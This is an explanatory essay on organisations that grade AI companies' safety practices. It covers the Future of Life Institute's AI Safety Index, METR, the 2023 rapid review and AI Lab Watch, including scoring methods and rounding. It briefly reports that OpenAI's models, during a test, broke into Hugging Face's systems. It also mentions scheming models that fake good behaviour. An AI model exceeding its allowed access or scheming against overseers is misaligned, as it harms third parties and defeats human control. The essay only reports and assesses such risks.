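# Outside Watchdogs That Grade AI Companies' Safety Practices

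## Who grades AI companies on safety, and what they have to go on

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading AI companies on safety. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The highest grade, a C+, went to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Seven outside experts assigned the grades. They relied mostly on public documents, plus a questionnaire that was optional for the companies.

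Since 2023, a small number of experts and organisations have published judgments of the safety practices of frontier AI companies, which develop models at or near the highest level of general capability. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The graders care most about severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or escaping its developers' control. They often publish their results as a scorecard, a table that gives each company a grade or percentage on a list of safety practices. Each item, such as "lets outsiders test models before release", is called an indicator.

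### From training to release

Much of what these graders read began as the work of a company's internal safety team, the employees who test its models, build safeguards and advise on whether to release a model. Before training ends, the team writes down threat models, meaning plausible ways a model could lead to severe harm. For each one it sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which the company would need stronger protection. During training the company saves intermediate versions of the model, which the team can test. After training the team tests the model more fully, compares the results with the thresholds and builds whatever safeguards it thinks necessary. It may train the model to refuse certain requests or add filters that screen questions and answers. It also has to protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, because a thief with a copy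 could run the model without the filters. The team then advises on release, but outsiders often cannot tell who makes the decision or who could overrule that person.

Companies set out these thresholds, and the promises attached to them, in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The evaluation nonprofit METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025, the first dating from September 2023. All twelve promised protections for models in use. Nine set capability thresholds, eight said when they would halt development, and seven promised to test in a way that would not understate what a model can do. But by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or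 voided pledges to pause. By contrast, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

A company publishes a system card (some companies say model card) with a particular model to report that model's safety tests. In a risk report, a company sets out how much danger its models pose and argues that this danger is acceptable. Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, has a section on whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by automating the research and development of better AI models.

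OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model at the next level, "Critical", needs them during development. The rating depends on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. One type is the uplift trial, in which people without specialist training attempt steps of a weapons-related task, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. The difference between the two groups' results is an estimate of how much the model helps. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

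A poor result can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard to bring out its abilities. Bringing out the most a model can do, through tools, prompts and repeated attempts, is called elicitation. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a practice computer network on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will probably report a failure. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who runs the model fifty times has about a 92% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.95^50). A system card's statement that a model "did not reach the threshold" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the testers allowed and which tools they gave it.

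### Five kinds of outsider

A watchdog is a person or organisation outside the AI companies and outside government that publishes judgments of the companies' safety practices. It needs nobody's permission and usually gets no special access. A watchdog can be independent of the companies without being neutral. The Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns as well as grades, and Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that several members of its panel share the institute's worries about advanced AI.

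An external evaluator tests a company's model directly, usually by agreement with the company. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company, with staff who have access to internal systems and records. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledges there that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to pay for them.

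An auditor checks whether a company's practices or claims meet a stated standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify what an AI company claims about its safety and security, and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Both tasks would require deep access to non-public information. They define four levels of assurance and put the best current practice at the first. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered, which they consider technically out of reach for now. Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess models for AI companies, so they have a stake in the case for more auditing.

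Finally, state institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models for their governments. They can draw on government expertise in weapons and intelligence that a nonprofit lacks, and they share some of what they learn only with officials.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. METR compared the companies' frameworks using public texts, as a watchdog would. It also tests models as an external evaluator, and since October 2026 it has had staff embedded at Anthropic. Its conclusions deserve different weight in each role because it had access to different information.

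### The ladder of access

How much an outsider can find out depends mostly on the access the company gives it, which ranges from documents on a website up to conversations with staff.

| What the outsider has | What it can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether a policy exists, what the company promises, which tests it reports | Whether the company ran the tests well; what it left out |
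| Answers to a questionnaire | Facts the company had not published, such as its rules on whistleblowing | Whether the answers are true; anything about a company that does not reply |
| The released model | What the public product will do, and how easily a user gets round its safeguards | The same model without safeguards; stronger models in use inside the company |
| An unreleased model | Whether a danger exists before the public meets it; whether the company's own results hold up | How the company weighs the findings, and who decides |
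| Internal records and staff | Whether the company followed its own rules; which results or objections never reached its reports | Whatever the company keeps off limits, and whatever nobody wrote down |

Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessment relies on public information and publicly available products. They object that this material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relies substantially on non-public evidence: internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey about the use of models within the company. The public gets summaries of this evidence, so a careful reader can check whether Anthropic's argument is coherent but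 has to trust the survey results.

A questionnaire can fill some gaps if the company completes it. Axios reported that five of the nine companies in the 2026 Index did; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

Access to unreleased models matters because companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and some models are never released. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions, a question it could not have answered by testing only released products.

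At the top level, the evidence looks much more like that of an ordinary investigation. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the company provided existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. The October 2026 arrangement goes further, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

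Even assessors embedded in a company can have little access. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in November 2026. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

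Access also comes with restrictions. A watchdog that uses only public documents can publish whatever it likes, but an evaluator with inside access has to negotiate with the company, which chooses whom to let in. CNA reported that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators on the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those on the upper two can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public. An evaluator who can share only part of what they know is still useful, as long as readers know where something was left out.

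### Three questions in one grade

A single grade tends to combine three questions: whether a company discloses what it does, whether it keeps its word, and whether its safety work is any good. The answers can differ a lot, so readers who want to know whether a company is open need a different grade from readers who want to know whether it is safe. Anthropic's C+, for example, averages, among other things, a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for "existential safety" (its readiness to keep control of far more capable systems).

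Disclosure is the easiest practice to grade from outside, and it affects the other grades. All three companies with failing grades in the 2026 Index were among the four that did not answer the questionnaire. A grade based on disclosures cannot distinguish a company that neglects safety from one that does not write about its safety work, though it seems likely that companies that disclose little also do little.

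Checking whether a company keeps its word means comparing its promises with its record. A company that promises almost nothing will pass easily. A company that rewrites a promise before it falls due, as with the pledges to pause, will also pass in a narrow sense. A check for broken promises could find nothing in that case, but comparing the old text with the new would show a retreat.

Substance is the hardest to grade, because even if experts could read every internal document, they would disagree about whether a given safeguard will hold against a more capable model. The Index panel judged the companies' work on existential safety "entirely inadequate", which reflects the state of the science as much as anyone's conduct.

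### The rapid review of October 2023

On 27 October 2023, days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published a list of 42 practices, in nine categories, that frontier AI companies should follow. Six companies released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. In an early scorecard, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared those policies with the government's list.

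Fifteen researchers took part, with backgrounds in AI safety, governance, risk and forecasting. For each practice, a company got 2 points if its policy met the recommendation, 1 if it "maybe" did and 0 if it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned or checked every score. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. One point is worth about 1.2 percentage points, so OpenAI finished a single point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The much larger gaps between OpenAI and the two lowest scorers, Amazon and Meta, are much harder to attribute to one scorer's judgment.

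The reviewers scored what the companies wrote about their own practices. Most of the points Anthropic lost were for controls over training data, and the reviewers thought it had misread the question as one about users' data. Amazon gave a short answer and lost points for what it left out. Microsoft lost points on its plans for handling more dangerous models because it referred the reader to a policy that OpenAI had not finished writing. Only Anthropic had published such a policy, the forerunner of today's safety frameworks. The reviewers did not test any models or see internal records, so a company that described a practice well but followed it badly would have received full marks.

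The scoring criteria also had problems. All six companies met the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers took as a sign that its wording might be too broad. Meta lost points mainly on securing model weights and preventing misuse, both of which are difficult for a company that lets anyone download its weights. Whether those deductions are fair depends on one's view of open release, which a points system cannot settle. Mistral raised the same objection to the Index in 2026.

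The reviewers called their work rapid, asked for criticism, and put the spreadsheet online so readers could enter their own scores. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the nine named authors, later built a scorecard by himself.

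## One expert scoring public records: AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched his scorecard website, AI Lab Watch, on 30 April 2024. He had been posting about the companies' safety policies on online forums since at least 2023. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he called the project unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". A friend did most of the web development and others advised him, but Stein-Perlman chose the criteria and did the scoring. He asked readers for corrections, collaborators and an institution willing to house the project.

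In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he had redone the content from scratch and that an outside group called Lightcone had designed the new site. He kept this version up to date for about four months.

### From a list of actions to a percentage

Stein-Perlman started with a list of things AI companies could do to make a catastrophe less likely. He grouped these criteria into categories and weighted each criterion and category. He then collected public information about each company, scored the company against the criteria, and combined the results into a percentage for each category. The overall score was the weighted average of the category percentages. Readers could click on any cell of the table to see the details behind it.

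The 2025 version had seven categories:

- Risk assessment covers dangerous capability evaluations, uplift trials and preparations for checking whether a model will behave well when the stakes are high.
- Scheming risk prevention is about models that might fake good behaviour and undermine safety measures in order to gain power. A company should be ready to prevent this, or at least to catch it, especially when it uses such models internally.
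- Boosting safety research means doing and publishing research on extreme risks, and giving outside researchers deep access to models.
- Misuse prevention applies to models that customers reach through an API, a connection that lets them use a model without having its weights.
- Preparation for extreme security means being able to protect weights and code from the world's best hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research.
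- Risk information sharing covers what a company discloses about incidents, risks and capabilities.
- Planning asks whether a company has prepared for dangerous capabilities to arrive soon and for safety to turn out to be hard.

The scores on AI Lab Watch (2025) as of 13 July 2025 were:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
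| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
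| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Anthropic's overall score is the sum of its category scores, each multiplied by its weight. In the order of the table, this is 11.88 + 0.63 + 9.52 + 1.44 + 0.36 + 2.80 + 0.84 = 27.47, which rounds to 27%.

Risk assessment and safety research account for 21.4 of those 27.5 points. Scheming, misuse and extreme security carry 45% of the weight, but Anthropic earned only 2.4 points from all three, and no company scored above 12% in any of them. Stein-Perlman thus judged that the leading companies were doing a fair amount of testing and publishing but had barely begun to prepare for the models he worried about most.

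### How much the weights matter

Stein-Perlman described the weights, and the scores on individual criteria, as "largely judgment calls". He weighted each criterion by how important it currently was for safety and how much signal it provided. Security, for example, might matter a great deal but still deserve a modest weight because outsiders can see so little of it. A reader who sees that security has a weight of 12% can't tell whether Stein-Perlman thought it fairly unimportant or just hard to observe.

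The choice of weights has little effect on the order of the top three companies. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would still lead with about 26%, followed by Google DeepMind with 20% and OpenAI with 15%. Google DeepMind scores higher than Anthropic on planning, but the two would tie overall only if planning's weight rose from 6% to about 39%, with the other weights shrinking in proportion.

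The lower rankings are more sensitive to the weights. OpenAI would catch Google DeepMind if risk information sharing counted for about 23% instead of 8%, which someone who cares a lot about openness could reasonably choose. Meta and xAI each scored 28% in one category, Meta for safety research and xAI for risk information sharing, and their scores everywhere else are identical. Swapping the weights of those two categories would therefore swap their overall scores. Meta ranks fourth only because AI Lab Watch gives more weight to publishing safety research than to disclosing risks.

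Anyone can redo these sums with different weights, but the percentages in the cells are much harder to check. Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment combines many smaller judgments about how good particular tests were, and a second expert would have to read the same documents to challenge it.

### The criticisms of 2024, and what the rebuild changed

The most detailed criticism at launch came from a commenter called Dan H. He was evidently Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, because he wrote in the first person about a bill the centre had co-sponsored. Hendrycks thought the site claimed to cover extreme risks in general but was really about one of them, AI escaping human control. For example, a company got twice as many points for having someone work on "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise models on tasks too difficult for people to check) as for red teaming, in which testers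 attack a model to find its flaws. He also thought the site counted similar work three times, under different headings. Stein-Perlman thanked him, said he had some factual disagreements, and offered a longer reply if readers wanted one.

The 2025 version still leans the same way, giving scheming a weight of 21% and misuse 12%, although the risk assessment category covers both kinds of danger. But readers can at least see this, because scheming has its own row and Stein-Perlman states on the front page that he worries about powerful AIs causing an existential catastrophe. The lean also has little effect on the scores. If the two weights were swapped, Anthropic would move from 27% to 28% and OpenAI from 17% to 18%, while Google DeepMind would stay at 21%.

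Another commenter objected that the site required particular countermeasures whether or not a company's models were dangerous enough to need them. One was customer identity checks, which are impossible to enforce once a company has published its weights and may not be worthwhile for a weak model. The commenter wanted companies to get credit for a credible plan to add such measures when they became necessary. Stein-Perlman agreed this was a flaw but doubted that fixing it would change any company's score. The rebuilt site's standard is that companies should *prepare* to prevent catastrophic misuse "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm", which is very close to what the commenter had asked for.

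But a criterion that rewards preparation can also reward mere promises. Hendrycks had complained that the 2024 version gave too many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. Stein-Perlman saw some value in commitments, since a company that announces a good practice is more likely to follow it and may draw others' attention to it. AI Lab Watch listed the companies' promises on a separate page, which he did not connect to the scores. None of the seven categories in 2025 is specifically about commitments. Companies may still have earned some points for good intentions within those categories, but the scores suggest that promises alone earned very little. OpenAI had a published safety framework and got 5% for misuse prevention and nothing for planning.

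Hendrycks also argued that the 2024 security scores seemed to rank the companies in reverse. Microsoft and Google have spent years protecting valuable systems, he wrote, and young companies like OpenAI and Anthropic can't match that experience quickly. Replying to the same point about Google on another forum, Stein-Perlman said he shared the impression but had not found a way to capture it with objective criteria and public information. In 2025 he instead scored companies on their readiness for the world's most capable attackers. Google DeepMind came first with 5%, Anthropic got 3%, and Microsoft and Meta got 0%. The new criterion is easier to defend, since nobody has shown that they could stop such an attack, but it doesn't show which company is most likely to lose its model weights to an ordinary criminal.

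### Leaving out lobbying

The rebuilt scorecard had no category for a company's influence on legislation. Hendrycks had suggested one in 2024, because some companies had fought California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill his centre co-sponsored, much harder than others. He thought this probably separated good companies from bad ones better than most of what the site measured. Stein-Perlman offered to link to a good account of the companies' lobbying if someone wrote one, and by July 2024 he had put up his own page on the subject. According to the summary on Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page, he concluded in his last newsletter that all the US frontier companies opposed strong regulation to varying degrees.

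So he was following the issue, and he seems to have left it out of the scores on purpose. When a reader asked him to add questions about government policy to *Questions for labs*, his list for the companies, he wasn't sure what that would achieve. He also thought it was sometimes fine for a company to tell governments somewhat different things in private than it said in public, which would make a score based on public statements misleading.

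He gave a more basic reason in July 2025, in an argument about xAI. Another commenter claimed that a company's stance on regulation was the "key question" about it. Stein-Perlman replied that most of a company's effect on the risk of catastrophe comes from how well it prepares for dangerous models. The two traced their disagreement to the commenter's belief that nothing an AI company was likely to do would make it safe to build systems much smarter than people. If that is right, the differences between companies' safety work hardly matter, and a scorecard should mostly measure whether companies help or hinder efforts to stop such systems from being built. Stein-Perlman thought that better preparation could reduce the risk, so he scored preparation. Evidence about the companies' current practices would not settle which of them was right about what to score.

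### What a percentage is good for

When Stein-Perlman announced the new version, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. A reader asked why the site then had so many numbers. He answered that they conveyed a lot of real information, that more cautious alternatives wouldn't, and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing what made them useful. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

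Another reader thought it silly to give "a score based on guesswork", and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Going by the site's description, a company with 100% would be doing everything on Stein-Perlman's list, and one with 37% would have earned a little over a third of the available credit under his weights. The scores aren't probabilities, and a company with 20% isn't twice as safe as one with 10%. The list also leaves out some important things because they are hard to measure, as the site acknowledges.

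The figures are even less useful for comparing one scorecard with another. In the rapid review of October 2023, Anthropic got 82% and Microsoft 75%. On AI Lab Watch in July 2025, they got 27% and 3%. The 2023 reviewers scored written policies, while Stein-Perlman looked for preparations against extreme risks, so the drop doesn't show that Microsoft had abandoned nearly all of its safety work. Hendrycks had noticed the problem when AI Lab Watch launched and Microsoft got 1% for risk assessment, even though it had promised the White House that it would check for several dangers. Microsoft's risk assessment score was still 1% in the rebuilt version.

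The one advantage of the low scores is that readers are less likely to assume the top company is safe. At launch, a commenter worried that readers would confuse relative and absolute responsibility, since a company could come first and still cause a catastrophe. A top score of 27% mostly prevents the confusion that a top score of 82% would encourage.

Publishing the numbers seems right on balance, but they are more useful as an index to the site than as a verdict on the companies. A reader who sees Google DeepMind at 26% for planning and OpenAI at 0% has good reason to click on both cells. Stein-Perlman also recommended reading the scores this way, writing that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers".

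### An audience of specialists

It was never entirely clear who the site was for. When asked at launch how it was supposed to do good, Stein-Perlman said the original goal had involved getting attention. He had realised some weeks earlier that he was not on track to get it, but he launched anyway, largely to find out from readers whether to continue. One reader suggested a simpler version that people would share, like the scorecards an Australian animal welfare group publishes before elections. Stein-Perlman expected someone else to make one soon, and thought that doing it himself would be demanding and involve trade-offs.

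Hendrycks doubted that the site could put any social pressure on the companies, because its criteria were too "quirky" and too close to the views of one community. The objection has some force, since an executive can dismiss a bad grade from one person with unusual opinions more easily than one from a broad group of experts. A visitor also complained that the site contained nothing about Stein-Perlman's credentials or why anyone should trust him. Even on the forums where he was well known, some readers had confused him with an Anthropic employee with a similar name, which probably hurt the scorecard's credibility because it ranked Anthropic first.

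Specialists found it more useful. One early supporter pointed out that people worried about AI risk often favoured Anthropic over OpenAI with only a shallow understanding of how the two differed, and hoped the site would give them a better one. The Future of Life Institute's Index, a much more public project, later reused some of the site's data.

### What one person can do

Stein-Perlman could work much faster than a panel. Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024. According to the dated list of his posts, Stein-Perlman wrote about it on 17 May and published a critique the next day, calling it "weak and unambitious". Before the end of the month he had also written about new commitments made at a summit in Seoul, the companies' limited use of external evaluators, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to give Anthropic's board some independence from its investors.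 Although he scored Anthropic highest, he suspected that the trust might be powerless and asked the company to share the details. Two weeks later he published new information from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, though he thought most of his questions remained open.

He could also follow a single document for months. OpenAI had promised a public scorecard showing a model's risk level in each of several categories, but when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that no category was above "Medium". Stein-Perlman pointed this out repeatedly. OpenAI eventually published a system card with most of what he had wanted, three months after the release and five days after one of his complaints. He did not claim credit, and OpenAI may well have planned to publish it then anyway. A panel that grades companies once or twice a year would probably have seen only the finished system card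 and missed the delay.

A scorecard also corrected a bias in this sort of commentary, because it gave a zero to a company that did nothing. Stein-Perlman admitted in July 2025 that he rarely criticised xAI and Meta, because they did so little on safety that there was hardly anything to write about. Someone who followed only his posts could have concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic were the worst offenders.

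Stein-Perlman revised the scores as the companies changed. Between July and September 2025, he raised OpenAI from 5% to 9% for misuse prevention, raised Meta and xAI from 1% to 6% for risk assessment, and lowered Google DeepMind from 56% to 52% for safety research. Because one person made all these judgments, they were probably more consistent with each other than seven people's would have been, but they also had all of his blind spots. Commenters found several real flaws within days of the 2024 launch, including some he had missed while building the site, but nobody was obliged to check each later update.

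### After September 2025

In a notice at the top of the site, Stein-Perlman announced that as of September 2025 he was no longer maintaining the scorecard, though he might return or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason, and does not appear to have explained the decision publicly since. On his forum profile, he describes his current work as "prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy", which means working out what donors should fund if they care most about the long-term future. His first post about donations after the notice dates from October 2025, so he may have found work he considered more valuable. In July 2026 he was still occasionally commenting on the companies, for instance after OpenAI's models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

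A close parallel is Larks, a forum writer who reviewed AI safety organisations every year for six years and then stopped. Larks did explain why. The review took a great deal of time, large donors had made it less useful to small ones, and Larks had acquired "a lot of conflicts of interests". Such conflicts are likely to trouble any lone expert in a small field, because people who know enough to grade the organisations tend to end up working for them, funding them or befriending their staff. A lone grader with a conflict has no one to take over the grade, whereas a panel member can step aside for it.

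Stein-Perlman saw the danger early, which is presumably why he asked for an institutional home on the day he launched. A successor could copy his criteria and weights in an afternoon, but would need far longer to learn the companies' documents well enough to justify scoring a set of biology tests at 44% rather than 30%. Two people who had learned them might still disagree. The scores have also quickly become outdated. They predate Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and the arrival of embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which bear directly on categories that made up more than a third of the total.

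## Expert panels: the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index divides the work that Stein-Perlman did alone. Staff at the Future of Life Institute choose the indicators and collect the evidence, and a panel of outside experts gives the grades. The July 2026 edition is the fourth, and the institute still listed it as current at the start of December 2026.

### How the panel reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute chose the companies by their rankings on 11 April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and by their continued investment in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek no longer had a top-ten model on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition. The nine companies do not include Microsoft and Amazon, which the October 2023 reviewers had scored.

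The staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment has six indicators, about tests for dangerous capabilities and who checks those tests. Current Harms has nine. Four are benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the rest include user privacy, serious incidents and military use. The four indicators for Safety Frameworks come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of companies' safety frameworks. Existential Safety also has four, on a company's strategy for keeping control of very advanced AI, its monitoring of models it uses internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. Governance and Accountability has one indicator about legal structure and three about whistleblowing. Information Sharing has the remaining ten, ranging from publishing a model's standing instructions to lobbying on AI laws.

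The evidence runs up to 3 June 2026 and comes mostly from public sources such as system cards, research papers, interviews with executives and news reports. The institute also emailed a survey to the nine companies on 20 April, and five answered. For the Chinese companies, the staff added a summary of Chinese regulation, because companies there may follow draft laws and government standards instead of publishing voluntary promises.

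On 3 June the seven reviewers received this material in grading sheets that set out the facts about each company side by side. Reviewers graded only the domains that suited their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and were free to decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains with equal weight.

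The grading sheets describe what each letter means, so in principle every company could get an A. For safety frameworks, a C means the company outlines risks and protections but lacks clear thresholds or details of who decides, and an F means there is no credible framework. But readers can't see how a reviewer got from the evidence to the letter, or how much weight each reviewer gave to, say, bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws in a model). Stein-Perlman, by contrast, published the weight he gave to each category and let readers click through to the reasons for a score.

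The grades were:

| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current Harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety Frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential Safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F | F |
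| Governance and Accountability (4) | B | C | C- | D+ | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information Sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Overall grade (score)** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** | **D+ (1.32)** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.65)** | **F (0.47)** | **F (0.33)** |
| Overall grade, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D | D- | D | D | not graded |

### What the letters leave out

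The institute uses the American grade-point system, in which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's six letter grades average (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55, but its published score is 2.66.

The likely explanation is rounding. The institute calls the grade-point values "boundaries", and its table gives each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches. A domain average of 2.65 would appear as a C+, which is worth 2.3, but the institute presumably used 2.65 in its own calculation. If it always rounds letters down this way, averaging them should give too low a figure for every company, and it does for all nine. Mistral's six letters average 0.12, but its published score is 0.33. An F loses the most information because it covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. Six companies got an F for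 existential safety, and readers can't tell whether the panel thought them equally bad.

The rounding rule also affects the headlines. The institute reported that three companies had failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Rounding each score to the nearest grade instead would have given xAI and DeepSeek a D-, and only Mistral would have failed. Anthropic would have received a B- and OpenAI a C+. The written results do list a C+ for OpenAI, but the table in the same document lists a C. The C is consistent with how the institute graded the other companies, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.

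The ranking is much more robust than the letter grades. If any one domain counted double, only Alibaba and Z.ai (the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI) could change places, even allowing for the decimals that the letters don't show. Alibaba would overtake Z.ai, by about 0.85 to 0.75, if that domain were governance. They could also swap places if it were a domain where they share a letter, since their scores are only 0.01 apart.

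Removing a domain can matter more. A reader who cares only about catastrophic risk might leave out Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba earned about a third of their points. Both would then score roughly 0.7, about level with xAI. The top four companies would stay in the same order.

### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute dates the first edition to November 2024. It had seven reviewers and covered six companies. Other editions came out in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The July 2026 edition was the first to include Mistral. It took 35 of its 37 indicators from the December 2025 edition and kept largely the same panel, with one new member, Robert Trager of Oxford University.

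Anthropic's overall grade has barely changed. Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian article that appears to describe the July 2025 edition, reports that Anthropic ranked first with a C+ and OpenAI second with a C. Anthropic received an A- in both governance and information sharing. A year later, its governance grade had fallen to a B and its information sharing grade to a B+, but its overall grade was still a C+.

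Between December 2025 and July 2026, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and only Meta's rose. Meta moved from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework and running more tests. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

Some of these changes may be smaller than they look. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could be a drop of 0.02 or 0.4 in its score. The institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the Current Harms domain. xAI got an F in that domain partly because of incidents, so the new indicators may have contributed to its fall.

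An unchanged grade is also hard to interpret. The models became much more capable over these editions, and safeguards that would have deserved a C in 2024 might be inadequate for a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Anthropic may have done far more safety work in 2026 than in 2025 and still got the same letter, because safety had become harder to achieve. The reviewers' written standards are absolute, but meeting a standard like "likely to prevent catastrophic risks" takes more work as the risks grow.

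### What the panel found

The three leaders shared a C+ in risk assessment, with OpenAI narrowly ahead because reviewers thought it tested for the broadest range of dangers. They credited Anthropic with strong tests of whether its models could do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. xAI's assessment had "gaping holes", including no data on AI research. The panel complained that no company had run an uplift trial on the model under review. Google DeepMind's grading sheet does include early results from a laboratory trial, but these seem to come from a report on its previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. One reviewer thought that even the leaders defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and didn't explain how they chose which risks to test for.

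Five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks. Reviewers found Anthropic's the most detailed, but they criticised the whole group for thresholds without numbers, unclear authority over releases and weakened pledges to pause. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can overrule its internal safety advisory group. The panel was a little generous to Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no published framework. That sounds like an F by the institute's own description, but both got a D- because they had signed general commitments and employed safety teams.

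Current Harms combines very different kinds of evidence, including benchmark results and documented incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI did best on the benchmarks, and Alibaba did better than expected. But reviewers considered a good benchmark result little more than "basic functionality", and documented incidents lowered several grades. xAI was criticised over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate child sexual abuse material on a large scale and to undress people in photographs. Meta's D- partly reflected a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

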